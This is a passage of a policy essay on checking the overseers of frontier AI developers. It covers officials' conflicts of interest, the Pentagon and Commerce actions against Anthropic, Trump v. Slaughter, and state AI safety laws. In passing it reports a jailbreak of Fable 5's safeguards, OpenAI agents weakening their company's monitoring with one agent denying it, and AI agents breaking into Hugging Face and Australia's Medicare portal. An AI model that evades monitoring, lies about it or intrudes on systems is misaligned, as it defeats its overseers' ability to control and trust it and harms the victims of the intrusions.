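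Quartz reports that defenders of government shareholdings say taxpayers deserve a return on the subsidies they provide, while critics say the deals reward political connections. It adds that allies could come to distrust American AI companies the way Washington distrusts the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Sacks also opposes government shareholdings and has warned against nationalization (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A separate public fund with non-voting shares would keep officials out of the companies' management, but it would do less to reduce the government's temptation to protect the shares' value. A tax could raise money for the public without favouring any one developer.

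### Officials' own investments

Officials can also have a personal financial stake in AI. Federal law makes it a crime for most of them to work on a matter that affects their own finances, but a superior can grant a waiver after judging the interest too small to influence the official's work. The president and vice president are exempt.

In 2025 the White House gave Sacks, then its AI and cryptocurrency "czar", waivers for both fields. According to the waivers, he had sold, or was selling, most of the relevant assets. That November the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman said he had complied with the rules.

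The count doesn't show how much Sacks stood to gain or that he changed any policy for his own benefit, and much of the software industry now has "ties to AI." But an official who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture should expect questions about his own interests, and a waiver from colleagues in the same White House is weak reassurance. A stricter rule could let advisers with such holdings work on general policy but bar them from decisions about individual developers.

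### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. As a customer, the government might want models that are reliable and hard to hack, which would help safety, but it might also want models with fewer restrictions.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reported that Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

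Anthropic (2026) explains in a court filing that the department had issued two separate designations under different laws. The company challenged them in different courts, with opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's action | Judges refused to suspend the other designation |
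| August and September | Found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The Washington judges had accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). But in September the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

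The government has a serious argument. A commander needs to know that software will work during an operation, and a supplier that can change it remotely might interfere. Limits on weapons and surveillance are also public decisions. If developers should not have a veto over safety rules, it is hard to see why they should have one over lawful military operations.

Anthropic was refusing to sell a particular service, so the Pentagon could have solved its problem by cancelling the contract and buying from another company. The supply-chain label went further by barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, although they could still use it for other work. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they may lose more than one contract if they keep a safety restriction the government dislikes.

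### The restrictions on Fable 5

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials on 11 June to report that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order arrived the next afternoon, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

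The two sides disagree about almost everything that happened in between. The table combines Axios' reporting, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the description of Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It found a few minor flaws, all previously known |
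| Did Anthropic have a chance to respond? | Officials spent hours asking it to fix or withdraw the model, and it refused | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| Had Anthropic been careful? | It showed a "lack of seriousness" about the release | It had tested the safeguards for weeks, with help from the US government and AISI |
| Why restrict only Anthropic? | No other model had reached the same level | Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws |

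Some of the government's evidence may be stronger than the public record suggests. According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Semafor the White House never mentioned this in their conversations.

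Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders would ask. Anthropic showed her the report, but her objection was technical, and other experts could check it if they had the same document.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the order, unlike the supply-chain label, had a plausible legal basis. Export law lets Commerce require a licence by sending a company a letter, without first asking for public comment. It is less clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, presumably because existing law didn't clearly cover it.

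Officials probably issued the order out of alarm rather than to punish Anthropic, though their bad relations with the company may have made them less willing to believe its explanation. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests a broader worry about hacking. The government also lifted the order in less than three weeks. On the other hand, Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government had no plans to restrict comparable models.

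The administration published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied, so nobody outside the government can settle the matter. Madison's objection to people judging their own cases applies here too, because the government was Anthropic's opponent in court when it shut down the company's best models.

The restrictions ended through negotiation. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce first let a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. In a letter of 30 June, Commerce removed the remaining controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, and to work with officials on how it would release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back (Cyber Security News, 2026).

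Those duties are sensible, but they came from a private bargain with one company, and officials can decide for themselves whether the company has kept its word. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process. A company that expects a 90-minute ultimatum has good reason not to volunteer bad news, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with officials.

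### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The day before Commerce lifted the controls, the Supreme Court made it much harder to keep such decisions out of a president's control. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

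In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the protection was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed it. Their reasoning was:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone.
2. Officials who carry out the laws are using that power on the president's behalf.
3. The president must therefore be able to dismiss them at will.

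An agency "executes" the law when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A regulator that could block AI models would almost certainly meet that definition. The ruling in *Slaughter* covers only the FTC, but similar protections against removal at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt. On the same day, the court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

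The decision made little direct difference to CAISI, which a cabinet secretary already controlled. It mainly affects any new AI agency. In 1974 Congress could separate the promoter of nuclear power from its regulator and protect the regulator's commissioners from dismissal. If Congress split Commerce's roles in the same way today, the president could probably dismiss the heads of both halves.

The majority argued that this makes government more accountable, because voters cannot remove an FTC commissioner but can hold a president responsible for what the commission does. The court quoted Madison, who argued in 1789 that officials should depend on the president, "and the President on the community". Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the idea of neutral experts running such agencies had come to look "quaint", according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal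 power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the ruling leaves a president "with far greater power than ever before". Slaughter said it would let presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs" (FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Democrats and some former officials feared politics would now influence rules on matters such as product safety and nuclear energy.

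The majority's argument works best when an agency has been captured by its industry, because an elected president can then replace its leaders. It works less well for individual decisions about AI models. A voter who dislikes how the president treated one developer has to weigh that against taxes, wars and every other issue, and may never see the evidence. A president in a second term doesn't face another election.

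Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. For example, a law could require four votes out of five to block a model, with no more than three commissioners from the same party. That would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company. But a president who wanted no regulation could then stop the agency from blocking any model by dismissing two commissioners and leaving their seats empty. Thomas takes the ruling as a reason to rely on an industry body's board, which a president could not dismiss.

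Congress can also require an agency to publish its evidence and give written reasons before it blocks a model. The Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. These rules would have forced Commerce to explain what was wrong with Fable 5, though they would not make officials independent.

### One party-state as promoter and regulator

Unlike Congress in 1974, China does not try to separate regulation from promotion. The Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator, is also an office of the Communist Party. It issued the 2023 rules on generative AI with six other bodies, including the state economic planning agency and the ministry that promotes industry. Under the rules, officials are to give equal weight to development and security. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

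The regulator also has links to shareholders in AI companies. In 2021 a state company, part-owned by a fund that the Cyberspace Administration had set up, bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, now one of the country's leading AI developers. The purchase gave the state company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Having a stake in the AI they regulate has sometimes led governments to write milder rules. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy.

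Chinese regulators can be very strict when the Communist Party's own interests are at stake. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. They also check AI services closely for forbidden political content. But they may pay less attention to the danger a model poses to everyone else if addressing it would conflict with the party's plans for growth.

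American officials have many of the same conflicts of interest, but they are less able to hide them or settle them internally. A newspaper counted Sacks's investments, and a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. Chinese developers can also sue government agencies, but both the judges and the regulators answer to the Communist Party.

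## How the public, states, courts and other countries can check the overseer

Reporters and judges can expose an overseer's conflicts of interest without its permission, but they usually get involved late and see little of its daily work. In the early 1990s, law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving an outsider a permanent place in that work.

### A third party at the table

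Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) starts from a dilemma. Regulation works better when officials and companies trust each other, but when the same inspectors deal with the same few companies for years, capture and corruption grow along with trust. An AI regulator could hardly avoid these conditions, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain the problem with figures from the political scientist John Scholz, who imagined an agency that regulates a polluting company:

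| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company follows the spirit of the law | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company cuts corners | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Strict enforcement removes another 25 tons and costs the company another $2 million, however the company behaves. Suppose those 25 tons are worth $1 million to the public. If an official gives the company's costs a weight of w and the public's benefit a weight of 1 − w, she will prefer strict enforcement only when

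(1 − w) × 1 > w × 2, which means w < 1/3.

An official with no sympathy for a company is tempted to enforce pointless rules even when the company cooperates. If she gives the company's costs more than a third of the weight in her decisions, she stops enforcing those rules, which is an improvement. But she also stops punishing the company for cutting corners, so it has no reason to behave well. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore think a little capture can be useful, as long as somebody makes sure officials still punish companies that cut corners.

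They would give that job to a public-interest group that could see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the company, and sue the company under the same law if the regulator did not. Most Australian states had recently given workplace safety representatives similar rights. A union's representative could accompany the inspector, read the report and pursue a case the inspector had dropped.

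The group does not have to be a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be good at policing car quality. For AI, an association of hospitals or banks would have technical staff who can understand hacking risks and a strong reason to care about them.

But companies can capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore make its position contestable, so that rival groups can see the same information and replace it if it becomes too lenient. One proposal they cite would give every citizen vouchers to assign to the groups they trust. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence.

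That criticism has some force for AI. Anthropic has already funded the campaign group Public First Action. If much of the wealth its founders have pledged to give away went to AI safety groups, few candidates for the third seat would be independent of the largest developers. Contestability is also harder to arrange when the information includes ways to get round a model's safeguards, because a regulator could clear staff from two or three groups to read such files, but not from thirty. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical.

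### When two examiners rate the same bank

American banking provides better evidence of what a second overseer can do. Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of the smaller banks, every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a set schedule, a bank cannot pick the more lenient examiner, and federal staff also examine banks that are not in trouble.

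*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation between state and federal examiners as a natural experiment. It compared the ratings that both gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised them more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

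The leniency probably did harm. States with a wider gap between the two sets of examiners' ratings had more bank failures, and individual banks with a wider gap were more likely to fail later. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, but they make it harder to dismiss the gap as a harmless difference in style.

State examiners were softer mainly where the local economy was weak, especially where unemployment was high. A shortage of money and skilled staff also made them softer. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were softer because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

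State regulators disputed some of the data and suspected bias, because two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks. CSBS, the state supervisors' association, sent the economists comments on an early version (CSBS 2012).

Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both examined these banks every year. Supervision became more lenient once they took turns, because the stricter examiner was absent half the time and the other could undo its work. A second overseer of AI should therefore examine the same developers at the same time as the first, and should not be able to cancel the first one's findings.

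The study doesn't imply that federal officials will be stricter about AI. California taxes the gains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees make on their shares, so it has a local economy to protect, as the bank examiners did. But the federal government also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to sell American AI abroad. Having two overseers is useful partly because they are unlikely to have exactly the same reasons.

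### California and New York

Two states, California and New York, already have laws that cover the same developers. The table compares the text of California's SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the final version of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York penalties come from a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

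| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Summaries of risks from models used internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
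| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can enforce the law | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
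| Public summary of incidents | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act and California's law require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's main addition is a specialist regulator, funded by a compulsory charge on large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the new office can write rules, and Davis Polk, another firm, says the office will enforce some provisions itself. California's emergency services office can receive a worrying report but must leave any penalty to the attorney general.

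New York's 72-hour deadline looks much tougher than California's, but both laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that it may seldom matter. The definition covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if somebody is hurt or killed;
- harm from a catastrophic risk (as in the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage);
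- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal probably don't qualify, since neither is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. The October cases, in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring and one agent denied it, come closer. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Near misses are often the best warning regulators get, and these laws let developers keep many of them private.

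The public also can't easily tell whether officials act on the reports they do receive. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals. If California's summary for 2027 listed four incidents, a reader would not know which companies were involved or whether officials had asked any questions about them. Each state could also publish how many inquiries it opened and how they ended, without revealing any secrets.

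### Whether federal law should override the states

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC argues no president or agency can repeal one, and that the group has contested every federal attempt since the order.

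Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but apparently not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would face audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

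Supporters of an override want to spare companies conflicting state rules, but they also have a democratic argument. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect decide what everyone gets, including people who cannot vote there. A national law would also be more useful than a state law if a dangerous model came from a developer with little business in that state.

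Opponents reply that states acted when Congress did not. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a response to the lack of federal rules, intended to gather evidence for later ones. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objects that the draft bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The industry trade group NetChoice also objected, complaining that the bill's audits would put trade secrets at risk.

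The Washington Examiner reports that under the draft, state attorneys general could still seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze and override a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. States could therefore enforce the law only when the federal government chose not to intervene.

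A better arrangement would be a federal minimum that states could enforce independently and exceed. Amodei's November outline would mostly work this way. Developers could file one set of documents with every regulator, which would remove much of the duplicated paperwork. Real conflicts would remain, such as a state forbidding something that federal law allows, so Congress might still need to reserve a few decisions for itself. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible.

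### Employees, private lawsuits and attorneys general

Documents and lawsuits are of little use if nobody outside the company knows what to ask for. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in a California Assembly analysis).

SB 53 now protects some of these employees. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous warnings and report on it to their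 directors every quarter.

But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who speak to journalists, which might be their only option left if the authorities ignored them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final New York law dropped whistleblower protection altogether.

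A regulator's own staff are best placed to expose its leniency. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the New York Fed, said it dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, largely because she had accused Goldman of ignoring official advice rather than breaking a law. That September, journalists broadcast her secret recordings of cautious, deferential colleagues, and the Senate later held a hearing. Much American AI oversight rests on voluntary standards, which a company can ignore without breaking a law, so a law to protect CAISI's staff should cover those who warn of dangers as well as those who report illegal acts.

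Neither state law lets the public sue a developer for breaking the law's main rules. SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general, and IRMI notes that the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. People can still sue under other laws. A legal advocacy organization has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no regulator requested, but it usually comes after the harm, may take years and often ends in a confidential settlement.

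Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has let citizens sue polluters, and sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to do something the law requires. An AI law could likewise let citizens ask a court to enforce a deadline for answering safety warnings, without the court having to decide whether the model was safe. Plaintiffs would still need to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the danger is a future catastrophe. Developers could also use similar lawsuits to harass a strict agency.

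State attorneys general can act without waiting for a private victim. Voters elect them in 43 states, and a president cannot dismiss them, which matters more since *Trump v. Slaughter*. In the 1990s, when federal regulation was weak, they sued the tobacco companies. The 1998 settlement cost the companies about $206 billion over 25 years and opened millions of internal documents to the public. But attorneys general need campaign money, many want higher office, and few have staff who can evaluate a frontier model. A shared technical team funded by several states would help with the last problem.

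### Seats, advocates and citizens chosen by lot

Under the all-affected principle, people exposed to AI's dangers should have a say even if they never sue anyone. The simplest way to give them one is to reserve seats for them on oversight bodies. SB 53 gives labour, consumer and ethics representatives six of the 14 seats on a group that will plan a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it, but no seat on any body that oversees developers. A reserved seat achieves little if its holder has no staff, because the other members will understand the papers better and can outvote her.

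A funded advocate would have more resources and information. Many American states have an office that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office's lawyers and economists read the company's accounts and challenge its figures before the regulator decides. In California, outside groups can also recover their costs from the utility if they contribute substantially to a decision. A similar office for AI, funded by a charge like New York's, could read confidential test results and argue against a release. Different people would need to appoint its director and the head of the regulator, or the same politician could weaken both.

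Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population, and pay for them to study a question and make recommendations. Members are hard to lobby because nobody knows in advance who they will be and they have no office to keep afterwards.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the EU's council of national governments. Sixty residents met for three weekends between February and April, questioned experts, deliberated in small groups and agreed on nine messages about how Europe should use AI. The panel had little visible effect on law. EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

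California has tied public deliberation more closely to policy. In May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, Governor Newsom ordered state departments, in their work on an executive order, to use the findings of an AI exercise run by Engaged California, the state's public engagement programme. Officials will therefore have to read the findings, though they can still choose which ones to take seriously.

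An assembly could advise on how much risk to accept, then meet again every two or three years to review whether the regulator had kept to that level. It would be poorly suited to checking individual models, which appear every few weeks. Its organizers would have considerable power because they would choose the witnesses and frame the question, so an opposition party or public auditor should have a say in both. The government should have to reply to each recommendation in writing.

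### Countries without frontier developers

These arrangements do little to help people abroad. Görgen writes that in September developers asked the UN Security Council for rules while planning their own standards body in private, and that most of the world was absent from the meetings that mattered. He reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

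People who want international oversight of AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency's inspectors verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. Inspectors count and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. Many countries have also accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, sometimes at 24 hours' notice. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

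The international AI bodies have nothing comparable:

| Body | Main work | Right to inspect | If somebody refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Yes, under binding agreements | Its board can go to the Security Council |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarizes research for governments | No | No penalty |
| Network of government AI testing institutes | Shares methods and runs joint tests | No; members rely on their own access | No penalty |
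| OECD reporting framework | Publishes companies' accounts of their safety practices | No | No penalty |

Countries without frontier AI developers benefit somewhat from these bodies. The UN panel's 40 experts come from every region, and Kenya belongs to the testers' network. But these countries can learn only what developers or better-equipped governments choose to share.

Copying the IAEA might not solve this. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Those two countries also have the leading AI developers and would probably demand a similar exemption, so inspectors might have full access only in countries without leading developers. The agency's inspections are also aimed at weapons, and on the safety of nuclear power plants it mainly publishes standards and sends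 experts to countries that invite them.

Inspectors can also find a violation and be unable to stop it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Models would be harder to track than plutonium, because a thief can copy one without removing the original. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in large data centres, but they would learn little from this about what a model can do.

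Countries without developers still control access to their own markets. The EU requires foreign companies that sell there to follow its AI Act. Brazil or Indonesia could do the same, but a smaller country that set its own conditions might lose access to the product. Several countries could share a testing institute and require developers to cooperate with it before selling in any of them, since a developer would lose more revenue by leaving a market of 500 million people than one of 10 million.

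A duty to warn would be easier to agree on than inspections. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, countries adopted a treaty that requires a government to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across their borders. A similar treaty for AI could require governments to make their developers notify the affected country, within 72 hours and through an official contact, of any break-in by their models. Developers would have to reveal what the model had done, but not how the model works.
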